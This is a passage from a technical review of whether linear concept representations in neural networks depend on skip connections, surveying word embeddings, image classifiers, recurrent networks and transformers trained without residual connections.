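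The researchers tested the full problem on artificial data with three to seven concepts, whose random dependencies did not have to satisfy the condition on the odds. Differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 among tokens, among contexts, and between tokens and contexts. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts, which may have favoured one direction per concept, but they also report reasonably linear results with fewer dimensions. Linearity also appeared with Adam instead of plain gradient descent.

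In LLaMA-2, the average difference between the representations of French sentences and their Spanish translations aligned better with the French–Spanish difference between words than with most unrelated concepts. The alignment was far weaker than in the simulations.

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves a related result for the full next-token loss when only the output matrix is trained. Given enough dimensions, gradient descent makes the logit differences between tokens that follow a context match their log-odds. It also separates these tokens from those that never follow the context by an ever-growing margin. This confirms both parts of the mechanism without assuming binary concepts, but it can't show that context vectors become linear, because they stay fixed.

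Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure "is not specific to the choice of model architecture". Their evidence supports this for the last layer. However, a lookup table can set each context's vector independently to reduce the loss, while a real network must compute all the vectors with the same weights, so its architecture could still affect how closely its vectors match the lookup table's.

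### Word embeddings

Word embeddings show that linear structure can appear in a trained model with no depth. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector and trains the dot products between vectors to predict which words occur near each other in text. Arithmetic on the trained vectors can then complete analogies. For example, "king" − "man" + "woman" lands near "queen". The training objective does not explicitly reward completing analogies, as Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) note in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*.

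With enough dimensions, the best dot product for words $i$ and $j$ is their pointwise mutual information (PMI), apart from adjustments for how the method samples words:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are their separate frequencies. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain the analogies by describing each word with binary attributes $a_{ik} = \pm 1$, such as male or female and royal or not. If each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, the ratio inside the logarithm is a product with one factor per attribute. The logarithm turns it into a sum:

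$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \sum_k \big[\delta_k + \eta_k(a_{ik}+a_{jk}) + \gamma_k a_{ik}a_{jk}\big]$$

where $\delta_k$, $\eta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are constants. Switching attribute $k$ of word $i$ from −1 to 1 changes its PMI with word $j$ by $2(\eta_k+\gamma_k a_{jk})$, whatever the other attributes of word $i$ are. Going from "king" to "queen" therefore has the same effect as going from "man" to "woman", and the two offsets are equal. This is the argument from token odds again, with neighbouring words in place of next tokens.

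The theory also explains why, in Wikipedia text, embeddings fitted to the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio completed analogies better than embeddings fitted to the ratio itself. It also accounts for an earlier finding that analogies still work when researchers remove every co-occurrence of the word pairs involved, such as "king" with "queen", because gender affects how often a word appears with many other words.

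Real vocabularies only partly fit the theory. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a similar method, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but less than 30% on a larger, more varied set.

The same kind of training does not always give one direction per concept either. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) study concepts with an order, such as months and years. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. They prove that the best embedding then consists of sine and cosine waves, and that the slowest pair of waves puts the months on a circle. They found the predicted shapes in both word embeddings and large language models.

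On a circle of months, December could be at (1, 0), March at (0, 1) and June at (−1, 0). Moving three months ahead means adding (−1, 1) to December but (−1, −1) to March, so no fixed vector means "three months later". A quarter turn, which is a linear map, moves every month three months ahead. Years instead lie along a rippled curve with two ends. A linear probe can still read the year by combining several waves, even though the year's representation is not one-dimensional.

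*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to next-token prediction. In its analysis, concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics, the directions that account for most of the variation. Its model, like Jiang and colleagues', treats each context as a separate input to a network with no intervening layers.

The training data also affects linearity in transformers. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that used a linear map to try to predict the vector for the second half of a fact from the first half. This tended to work for relations whose two halves often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, and to fail for rarer ones, such as companies and their CEOs. Both kinds of relation pass through the same skip connections, so addition cannot explain the difference.

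### Getting from the last layer to the middle

Lee and colleagues emphasize that the guarantees by Park's and Jiang's groups apply only to the vector that the output matrix multiplies, while experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Several known nonlinear representations come from the last layer. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch an open problem.

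Skip connections could extend linearity from the output to earlier layers, because a concept written along $v$ in a middle layer reaches the final vector as $v$ unless later layers change it. But the algebra doesn't guarantee a constant offset in the middle layers, since later layers can add whatever is missing. Copying also predicts that middle layers use the same directions as the output, but in Gemma-3-4B the directions that best revealed a word at layer 8 were nearly at right angles to the output directions. Linear features could also arise because every layer begins with a matrix multiplication. If a concept has one direction, a neuron can detect it in all contexts with one set of weights. This favors linear features in the previous layer's output, much as the output matrix favors them in the last layer's. The same effect would occur in networks without skip connections, and the directions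 could differ from layer to layer. But it doesn't require features to be linear, because a layer can also read other formats. For example, the concept "match" from the earlier gated unit has no single direction, but two ReLU neurons can detect it.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give the matrix explanation a precise form. They study networks of matrices with no skip connections and no nonlinear functions, which learn two binary concepts such as shape and color. Their score $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the shape difference among red objects and the shape difference among blue ones. It is 1 if shape has the same direction for both colors. If all layers amplify each component of the data equally, the score at layer $\ell$ of $L$ satisfies

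$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_\ell = \Big(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\Big)\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_{\mathrm{input}} + \frac{\ell}{L}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_L$$

Because arctanh stretches the scale near 1, a score that is 0 for the inputs and 0.96 at the last layer is 0.75 halfway through. Training can therefore make middle layers more linear without skip connections.

However, in such a case this formula gives a score that rises steadily towards the last layer, so it doesn't explain why language models often score highest in the middle layers. The networks also train on squared error instead of cross-entropy, and they have no nonlinear functions, so they can compute only linear maps.

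Nonlinear functions weaken the result. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that applying ReLU cannot raise a positive score and generally lowers it. They found a similar effect in the transformer Gemma 4 E2B, where replacing the nonlinear function in the last MLP with the identity function raised the score for all 18 translation concepts tested and made probes about one percentage point more accurate on average.

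ReLU also makes the result depend more on the data. The linear networks reach a final score of 1 whenever the training targets are perfectly linear, whatever the inputs. With ReLU, the score can stay below 1 if the inputs mainly encode combinations of shape and color rather than shape itself.

Yang and colleagues also trained small ResNets of several depths on images. The score rose from layer to layer as predicted, but copying along the skip connections could have contributed to the rise. Their theory doesn't cover deep nonlinear networks, though they did train a deep ReLU network on artificial data. In that network, a shape probe fitted only to red objects made fewer errors on blue ones as the score rose.

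## Linear features in networks without skip connections

Researchers have found directions for concepts in deep networks without skip connections, including image classifiers, image generators and recurrent networks, in some cases before the first transformer appeared in 2017. These findings suggest that linear features don't require skip connections, though most of the studies establish only one or two of the four properties of a linear feature. Word embeddings can't be used to test this, because they have no layers for a skip connection to bypass.

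### Image classifiers

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear probe at each layer of several image classifiers to predict the same classes as the classifier. In a small network for handwritten digits, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, the probe's error fell at nearly every step through the network. It also fell almost steadily with depth in Inception v3, a much deeper classifier of ImageNet photographs. The blocks of Inception v3 run several convolutions in parallel and concatenate the results, so no path adds a block's input to its output.

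In ResNet-50, which has skip connections, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last. The two networks' error rates are not comparable, because the probes used 1,000 random activations per layer in Inception v3 and one value per channel in ResNet-50.

The classes therefore become more readable with depth in a plain network. The probes did not test whether the classes were also steerable, additive or one-dimensional. Classes are also the easiest concepts to find, because the last layer is a linear classifier and training pushes the earlier layers to separate the classes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes: with optimal output weights, training accuracy rises exactly when the hidden layer's outputs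 become more linearly separable. This nearly restates what the output layer does. Their experiments covered plain networks such as AlexNet and VGGNet as well as ResNets and vision transformers.

A probe can have low error even if the network has not learned the feature. In Alain and Bengio's digit classifier, layers with random weights lowered probe error from 8% to 2% before the network was trained.

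Alain and Bengio also probed a network of 128 fully connected layers with 128 units each, which is too deep to train in the usual way. With one long skip connection around the first half, the network learned to classify digits, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers. The skip connection made training possible by letting the signal bypass those layers, so it did nothing to make their features readable. This result may not apply to ResNets, because one connection across 64 layers is very different from one around every layer.

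### Directions for concepts that are not classes

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues looked for concepts that a network had no training labels for, such as "striped". Their main network was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which has no skip connections. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on one layer's activations to distinguish images that show the concept from random images that do not. The classifier's weights give the concept's direction $v$. On held-out images, the classifiers for colors were accurate at every layer, while those for objects and people improved with depth.

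To test whether the network uses a concept, they computed how a small step along its direction changes the logit of a class $k$:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $l$ for image $x$, and $h_k$ is the function the later layers apply to that vector to compute the logit. The concept's score for a class is the fraction of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. "Striped" scored high for zebras and "red" for fire engines.

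Any set of images gives some direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure with 500 sets of random images. They kept only directions whose scores differed consistently from 0.5. This removed a misleading high score for "dotted" with zebras at one layer. They also trained networks on pictures with written captions that were sometimes wrong. The scores closely matched how much each network relied on the picture, as judged by its accuracy without captions.

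These concepts are readable and partly steerable. The derivative measures the effect of only very small steps, and the score uses only the derivative's sign, so neither shows that adding the direction for stripes would make the network classify an image as a zebra. The directions can also contain related concepts. For example, sorting pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO" put pinstripes first. Still, GoogLeNet has no direct path to the output, so the effect of a small step along "striped" must pass through every later layer.

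*FastCAV* (2025) introduces a faster way to compute such directions and repeats several of the tests on GoogLeNet. It also finds that "red" is the most important of four colors for fire engines and ladybugs.

### Splitting activations into sums

To show that features are additive, researchers need to account for a layer's whole activation vector. Single neurons are a poor starting point because many respond to several unrelated things. In 2020, Olah and colleagues catalogued the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers but could not categorize all of them.

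Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to these layers with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a large set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i(x)$ its strength for this input, and $b$ a constant vector. Olah's group had found neurons that detect curves at particular orientations, with gaps between them. The autoencoder found features that fill several of the gaps. It also split a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations into a feature for each, plus a leftover feature for both. The leftover shrank when Gorton increased the penalty on active features.

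Gorton's work supports additive features in a network without skip connections. But the method assumes that activations are sums, so its success is weaker evidence than passing a test it could have failed. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples instead of a systematic survey. Gorton also does not test whether adding a feature's direction changes the network's output.

The features can also span more than one branch or layer. In one layer, even the feature most concentrated in the branch with the largest convolutions had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also gives examples of features that extend across layers.

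Each curve orientation has a direction, but orientation itself is not one-dimensional. It repeats after a full turn, so its values form a circle, as the months do.

### Arithmetic in an image generator

A fixed offset can also represent a concept in deep image-generating networks without skip connections. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) introduced DCGAN, whose generator turns a vector of random numbers into a picture through a series of convolutional layers. The researchers took the input vectors for pictures of men with glasses, subtracted those for men without glasses and added those for women without glasses. Given the result, the generator produced pictures of women with glasses.

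In this example, the same offset steers glasses for both men and women, as we would expect if glasses and gender are additive. However, the arithmetic happens in the generator's input, not in a middle layer. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) notes that the arithmetic worked poorly with single vectors and needed an average of three for each kind of picture. The difference between two individual vectors presumably contains much besides glasses.

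### Recurrent networks

The simplest recurrent networks, often called vanilla RNNs, compute a new state from the old one and the current input:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Gated recurrent networks are harder to classify. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the update is

$$h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t\odot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the proposed new content, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the gate $z_t$ contains numbers between 0 and 1. Where the gate is 0, the network copies the old state exactly, as a skip connection would. Where it is 0.5, the old value shrinks by half. An LSTM, another gated design, carries a similar running state. These networks may have no skip connections around their layers, but they carry information forward through time by addition.

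Recurrent networks apply the same matrices at every token, so even a vanilla RNN has one set of coordinates throughout a sequence. Vanilla RNNs can therefore show whether linear features need additive copying, but not whether they need shared coordinates.

The best-known linear feature in a recurrent network is a sentiment unit in a gated network. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a one-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. A threshold on this single unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. When the researchers fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote, it produced positive or negative reviews, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences.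 Sentiment in this model is therefore readable, steerable and very nearly one-dimensional, but the researchers did not test whether it is additive.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained vanilla RNNs, as well as transformers, LSTMs and GRUs, to predict sequences from random processes whose hidden workings they knew. The best predictor of such a process tracks a belief, a set of numbers that summarizes the past information useful for predicting the future.

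For example, suppose a machine is permanently in state A or state B, and outputs a 1 with a probability of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B. If $b$ is the probability that it is in A, the next output is a 1 with probability $0.2 + 0.7b$. After a 1, the belief becomes

$$b' = \frac{0.9\,b}{0.2+0.7\,b}$$

so a belief of 0.5 rises to 0.82. The update is nonlinear, but a network could still store $b$ along a direction.

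Riechers and colleagues found that a single affine map could recover the belief from the activations of every type of trained network. The errors were much larger for untrained networks, so this result differs from Alain and Bengio's, in which classes were readable from random layers. It also doesn't follow directly from the softmax argument, because that argument concerns the log-odds of tokens, which are not a linear function of $b$. The study did not alter the belief in the activations to test whether the predictions would change accordingly. Because the map used all layers together, the result also does not show which layers of a deep network contain the belief.

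One of the processes has three hidden states, so the belief over those states is a point in a triangle and needs two dimensions. The plain recurrent networks therefore contain readable features that are not one-dimensional.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives evidence on the additive property by training networks on sequences produced by five independent processes. A network could give each process its own few dimensions and add the five parts together, or it could represent every combination of states separately. The additive representation should need 10 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance, while the other should need 136.

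A vanilla RNN with 32 units used about 10 dimensions, close to the transformer, and a linear map could read all five processes. With 64 units it used about 16. A linear map could also read the processes in LSTMs, but with 32 units they already used more dimensions than the vanilla RNN. In this comparison, the vanilla RNN was closer to the transformer than the LSTM was, although only the LSTM has additive copying. A shortage of space does not fully explain the preference for the additive solution, because even RNNs large enough for the combined solution stayed much closer to the additive one.

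*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) also finds that recurrent states are less compact. In 60 LSTMs and GRUs trained to predict the moves of simulated walkers on a grid, the states contained the summary of past moves needed for prediction, but within a larger subspace that also held other variation.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

Gated networks also provide the clearest case of a feature that no linear probe can read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. The smallest networks stored every token in the same space and marked each token's position in the sequence by the magnitude of its vector. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to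 remove the largest layer before it can read the next.

They illustrate the scheme with a toy model that adds each token's vector to a running sum and multiplies the scale by 0.4 each time. Suppose token A has the vector (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1). The sequence ABB becomes

$$1\,(1,0) + 0.4\,(0,1) + 0.16\,(0,1) = (1,\ 0.56)$$

The first coordinate is larger, so the model outputs A. It then subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.56), and outputs B. Subtracting (0, 0.4) leaves (0, 0.16), so the last token is also B. This works because 0.4 is less than 0.5, which keeps each token's weight larger than the sum of all later weights.

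A linear probe could read the first token from this sum, but not the second:

| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Second token | A | A | B | B | A | A | B | B |

The two coordinates always add up to 1.56, so every weighted sum of them puts the sequences in this order, in reverse order, or all at the same value. So no threshold on such a sum separates the sequences with A in second place from those with B there.

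Yet adding (−0.4, 0.4) changes the second token from A to B in every sequence, so the second token is steerable and additive but not readable.

Csordás and colleagues tested three ways of changing a token in a trained GRU's state. The first replaced a subspace that belongs to a single position, and the second replaced subspaces that belong to pairs of neighbouring tokens. The third, the onion edit, added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended sequence.

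| Units in the GRU | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for one position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspaces for pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In networks with 48 or 64 units, only the onion edit worked. In the 64-unit networks, a linear probe predicted the whole sequence with 1% accuracy and a small nonlinear network did so with 4%, while a probe that removed one token at a time reached 97%. In the largest networks, each position had its own subspace, and a linear probe reached 99%.

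The onion edit also works on the large networks, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion representation. The researchers suspect that the edit can imitate the way the large networks' gates close one after another.

The same architecture produces both schemes by using its gates differently. A large GRU closes different gate entries sharply at different times, so each entry keeps the token that was current when it closed. A small GRU closes all its entries gradually and together, so later tokens enter at a smaller scale. The small GRU probably uses the onion scheme because it lacks room for separate subspaces. With 30 symbols and up to nine positions, separate subspaces require the network to distinguish about 300 directions, while the onion scheme requires only 30.

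Even small networks developed the scheme only when they received their own previous output while repeating the sequence, which let them remove each token after producing it. Without that feedback, 64-unit GRUs solved the task with a representation that a linear probe could read with 89% accuracy. Csordás and colleagues point out that an onion representation suits recalling a sequence in order but may not be useful for more complex tasks.

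Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied an LSTM trained to repeat English words from their phonemes, the sounds that make them up. A phoneme's contribution to the state both shrank and rotated with position. Edits that included this rotation changed phonemes more reliably than edits that only scaled them, and a control showed that the extra parameters did not explain the improvement. Edits with rotation also did better than edits based on a separate subspace for each position. Position in this network therefore depends on both magnitude and direction.

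### Circles in transformers

Transformers with skip connections do not store every concept along one direction either. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need several dimensions. They grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions and looked at the shape of each group's activations. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in calendar order.

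To test whether models use these circles, the researchers asked questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the day's point on the circle to another day's position and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so having a circle does not prove that a model can calculate with it.

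The days lack only the one-dimensional property, for the same reason as the months. Each day can still be read on its own. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Engels and colleagues call such features linear in the sense that they lie in a small linear subspace.

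The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

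When a prompt left the day uncertain, the activation moved mainly along the spokes, which are lines running outward through the days. No activations from natural text fell in the gaps between the spokes. The weekdays thus look more like seven separate directions with varying strength, which is closer to ordinary linear features, although their order still depends on the plane they share.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests that in transformers with LayerNorm, the length of a vector encodes how deeply a word is nested in the sentence's grammar. Length is not a weighted sum of activations, so nesting depth would be a nonlinear feature. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis that may not apply to models with RMSNorm.

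### All four combinations

| | Linear on the properties tested | Fails at least one property |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connections | Park and colleagues: the French–Spanish direction in LLaMA-2 | Engels and colleagues: weekdays on a circle in Mistral 7B (not one-dimensional) |
| No skip connections | Kim and colleagues: "striped" and other concepts in GoogLeNet | Riechers and colleagues: beliefs in vanilla RNNs (not one-dimensional); Csordás and colleagues: tokens in small GRUs (not readable) |

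Linear and nonlinear features both occur in networks with and without skip connections, so the presence of skip connections does not determine whether a feature is linear. GoogLeNet has no skip connections but has readable features that influence the output, so skip connections are not necessary, at least for features of this kind. This conclusion doesn't depend on the gated networks.

The evidence that skip connections are not sufficient for linear features depends more on definitions. If every feature in a small linear subspace counts as linear, the weekdays and the beliefs would move to the left column. The small GRUs would stay on the right because no linear map can decode their tokens, but their row depends on whether additive copying through time counts as a skip connection. If it does, they are a direct counterexample to sufficiency. Otherwise, the main candidate left in the top right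 cell is the tentative result on vector length.

Each cell describes particular features, not whole networks. None of these studies compares two networks that perform equally well and differ only in their skip connections, so skip connections could still make linear features stronger or more common.

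## Transformers with skip connections removed or changed

The networks without skip connections in the last section were image classifiers, image generators and recurrent networks, which differ from transformers in many other ways. A closer comparison would use two transformers that differ only in their skip connections. Researchers can now train transformers without skip connections, called skipless or residual-free transformers, to nearly the accuracy of ordinary ones. In vision transformers, linear probes work about as well without skip connections as with them. It is still unknown whether the output matrix can decode the middle layers of a residual-free model. Literature searches in December 2026 found no study that applied the logit, tuned or Jacobian lens to a residual-free language model.

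### Why attention needs skip connections

Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from several tokens, and repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors alike. Suppose two tokens each put a weight of 0.6 on themselves and 0.4 on the other, and $W_O W_V$ leaves vectors unchanged. Without skip connections, each attention layer keeps the average of the two vectors and multiplies their difference by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. After 12 layers, the difference is about four billionths of its original size. Researchers call this rank collapse because the matrix whose rows are the tokens' vectors is then very close to rank 1.

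With skip connections, each layer doubles the average and multiplies the difference by 1.2. The ratio of the difference to the average is therefore multiplied by 0.6 at each layer, and after 12 layers it is 0.2% of its original value. That is about 500,000 times as much as without skip connections.

The same factors make training difficult. A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. In the example, it is 1/0.2 = 5 for one attention layer and $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, for 12 layers. With skip connections, it is 2/1.2 for one layer and about 460 for 12. When the condition number is large, some changes to an early layer affect the output greatly and others hardly at all, so no single step size suits all of them.

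*Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for full transformers. A skip connection adds the identity matrix to each layer's derivative, which keeps the smallest singular values away from zero. This matters more for attention than for the MLPs, because an untrained attention layer spreads its weights almost evenly over all tokens. The analysis assumes the whole network is no worse conditioned than its worst layer, which the researchers acknowledge is not always true.

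Experiments that remove only some of the skip connections also suggest that attention is the main problem. Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, trained small GPT-style models on character-level Shakespeare and larger ones on web text. The table gives the best held-out loss, with the standard deviation where Babariya trained several models.

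| Skip connections kept | 10 million parameters | 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.50 | 4.58 ± 0.01 |
| Around attention only | 1.58 ± 0.003 | 6.04 ± 0.36 |
| Around MLPs only | 3.35 ± 0.002 | 7.57 ± 0.001 |
| Neither | 3.36 | 7.58 |

A model that predicted characters only from their overall frequencies could reach a loss of roughly 3.35. We would expect this loss if all tokens had the same vector, because the model's predictions could then no longer depend on context. The small model that kept only its attention skip connections did nearly as well as the full model.

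However, that result depends on details of the code. In Babariya's first implementation, all three reduced models got stuck at a loss of about 3.35, and a later attempt to reproduce the better result gave 2.59 ± 0.54. A controlled run with eight random seeds then gave the value in the table. Babariya has not isolated the cause of these differences. Babariya also notes that the usual initialization assumes a skip connection, so these losses measure the effect of removing the connection without adapting the rest of training.

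### Training transformers without skip connections

In 2023, Bobby He, James Martens and colleagues trained language models without skip connections by modifying attention so that untrained layers would not make the tokens' representations alike. According to Ji and colleagues' 2026 paper on heavy-tailed activations, these models needed about five times as many training steps as ordinary ones.

*Cutting the Skip* leaves the architecture alone and changes only the initial weights. In the notation used here, the attention matrices start as

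$$W_Q^\top W_K = \alpha Z + \beta I, \qquad W_O W_V = c^2 R$$

where $Z$ is a random matrix, $R$ a random orthogonal matrix, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$ are constants. The term $\beta I$ adds a multiple of the dot product of two tokens' vectors to their attention score. This product is usually largest for a token with itself, so each token starts by attending mostly to itself. If the weights in the example were 0.95 and 0.05, the difference between the tokens would shrink by only a tenth per layer, and 28% of it would remain after 12 layers.

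An attention layer with these weights initially acts much like a skip connection, since it passes on each token's vector almost whole, but rotated by $R$. Each layer has its own $R$, so the initialization solves the training problem without giving the layers shared coordinates.

The researchers trained 12-layer vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, to classify ImageNet photographs. They used AdamW and SOAP, an optimizer that accounts for how the weights within a matrix interact. They trained all models for the same number of passes over the data.

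| ImageNet accuracy | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With skip connections | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Without, usual initialization | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| Without, new initialization | 78.1% | 80.8% |

The best skipless model reached 80.8% and the best ordinary one reached 80.3%, but they used different optimizers. The skipless model was 0.7 percentage points ahead when both used SOAP and 2.2 points behind when both used AdamW. A 12-layer vision transformer can therefore be accurate without skip connections, although its accuracy then depends more on the choice of optimizer.

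Another approach is to stop attention from averaging. In *Orthogonal Self-Attention*, Zhang and Martens (2026) make the matrix of attention weights orthogonal, so that it rotates the set of tokens instead of pulling them together. They prove that untrained layers with such attention preserve the rank of the token vectors. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a model without skip connections or normalization matched an ordinary vision transformer on test images. The method doesn't suit standard language models, in which each token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

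### Linear probes without skip connections

*Cutting the Skip* also tests how well linear probes work on skipless transformers. The test used smaller models trained on unlabeled images. Because this training did not directly encourage the models to separate the probed categories, the test is more informative than probing a classifier for its own classes.

The researchers froze the model's weights and trained a linear classifier to label each part of an image with the object or material it shows. They scored the classifier by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the categories, with 100 as a perfect score. The table gives the fully trained models' scores on three image collections, first for the model with skip connections and then for the one without.

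| Activations and optimizer | VOC2012 | COCO-Stuff | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, AdamW | 56.3 / 62.3 | 24.6 / 24.9 | 23.7 / 22.5 |
| One layer, SOAP | 51.3 / 57.6 | 21.3 / 23.5 | 20.5 / 21.3 |
| Several layers, AdamW | 61.6 / 65.4 | 26.7 / 28.0 | 26.0 / 26.3 |
| Several layers, SOAP | 61.3 / 59.5 | 25.9 / 25.1 | 25.3 / 23.7 |

The skipless model was easier to read in eight of the twelve comparisons. The researchers suggest that ordinary models do better on ADE20K when the probe uses one layer because skip connections combine information from several layers, which helps with complex scenes. The skipless AdamW model does catch up when the probe can use several layers. But the skipless SOAP model is ahead with one layer and behind with several, so this explanation doesn't fit both pairs of models.

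Training length also affects the scores. On COCO-Stuff, the skipless AdamW model with one layer scored 28.3 after 200 passes over the data but 24.9 after 300, so differences of a point or two between the models mean little.

These results are good evidence that a transformer doesn't need skip connections to represent visual categories in a linearly readable way. They are no evidence that skip connections consistently make the categories easier to read. The findings on GoogLeNet and vanilla RNNs agree with this, but here the two networks being compared have the same layers and similar training.

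The researchers also used an algorithm that finds the main object in an image by grouping patches with similar activations. On VOC2012, the skipless AdamW model scored 53.5 and the ordinary one 32.3. Switching the ordinary model to SOAP raised its score to 49.4, so changing the optimizer helped nearly as much as removing the skip connections. The test measures similarity between patches, so it doesn't show that objects correspond to particular directions.

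Probes show only that a category is readable. The experiments do not test whether adding a category's direction changes what the model does, or whether the directions for two categories add up when both are present. They also do not test the logit lens. The ImageNet classifiers end in a layer that turns the final vector into class scores, and one could apply that layer to earlier vectors in the same way, but the paper evaluates these models by their accuracy and training loss.

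### Residual-free language models

The logit lens is mostly used on language models, which usually have more than 12 layers. In May 2026, Ji and colleagues reported training language models with 24 layers and no skip connections. The main models had 194 million parameters and were trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text.

The recipe initializes the attention and MLP matrices to be orthogonal, up to a scale factor. Its optimizer, KL Shampoo, treats each weight matrix as a whole, which helps keep the matrices close to orthogonal. The model also divides its attention scores by a factor that grows by 10% with each layer and reaches about 10 by layer 24. The researchers added this scaling to stop attention from settling on single tokens in deep layers.

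Skipless training fails without the first two parts of the recipe. With the usual initialization, the loss got stuck near 7.4, a perplexity of about 1,600. With orthogonal initialization but AdamW as the optimizer, the best stable run reached only 6.5 after 20,000 steps. With the full recipe, the loss reached 2.67, a perplexity of about 14.

Skipless models were slightly less accurate than ordinary models trained with the same optimizer. On eight multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, the skipless model with 194 million parameters averaged 43.5%, compared with 45.2% for the ordinary model. With 730 million parameters, the averages were 45.7% and 48.4%. Guessing would score about 35%, so the skipless model lost about a sixth of the ordinary model's margin over guessing at the smaller size and about a fifth at the larger one.

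Part of the gap may come from the initialization, optimizer and attention scaling rather than the missing skip connections. An ordinary model of the smaller size, trained with the same three settings, scored 44.6%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much they would vary with a different random seed.

Ji and colleagues wanted models that still work when their activations are stored with few bits. They did not apply a lens, train probes or steer the models. But their matched pairs are close to what such tests need, because the two models in each pair have the same dimensions and were trained on the same text in the same order.

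### Why a collapsed network is no test

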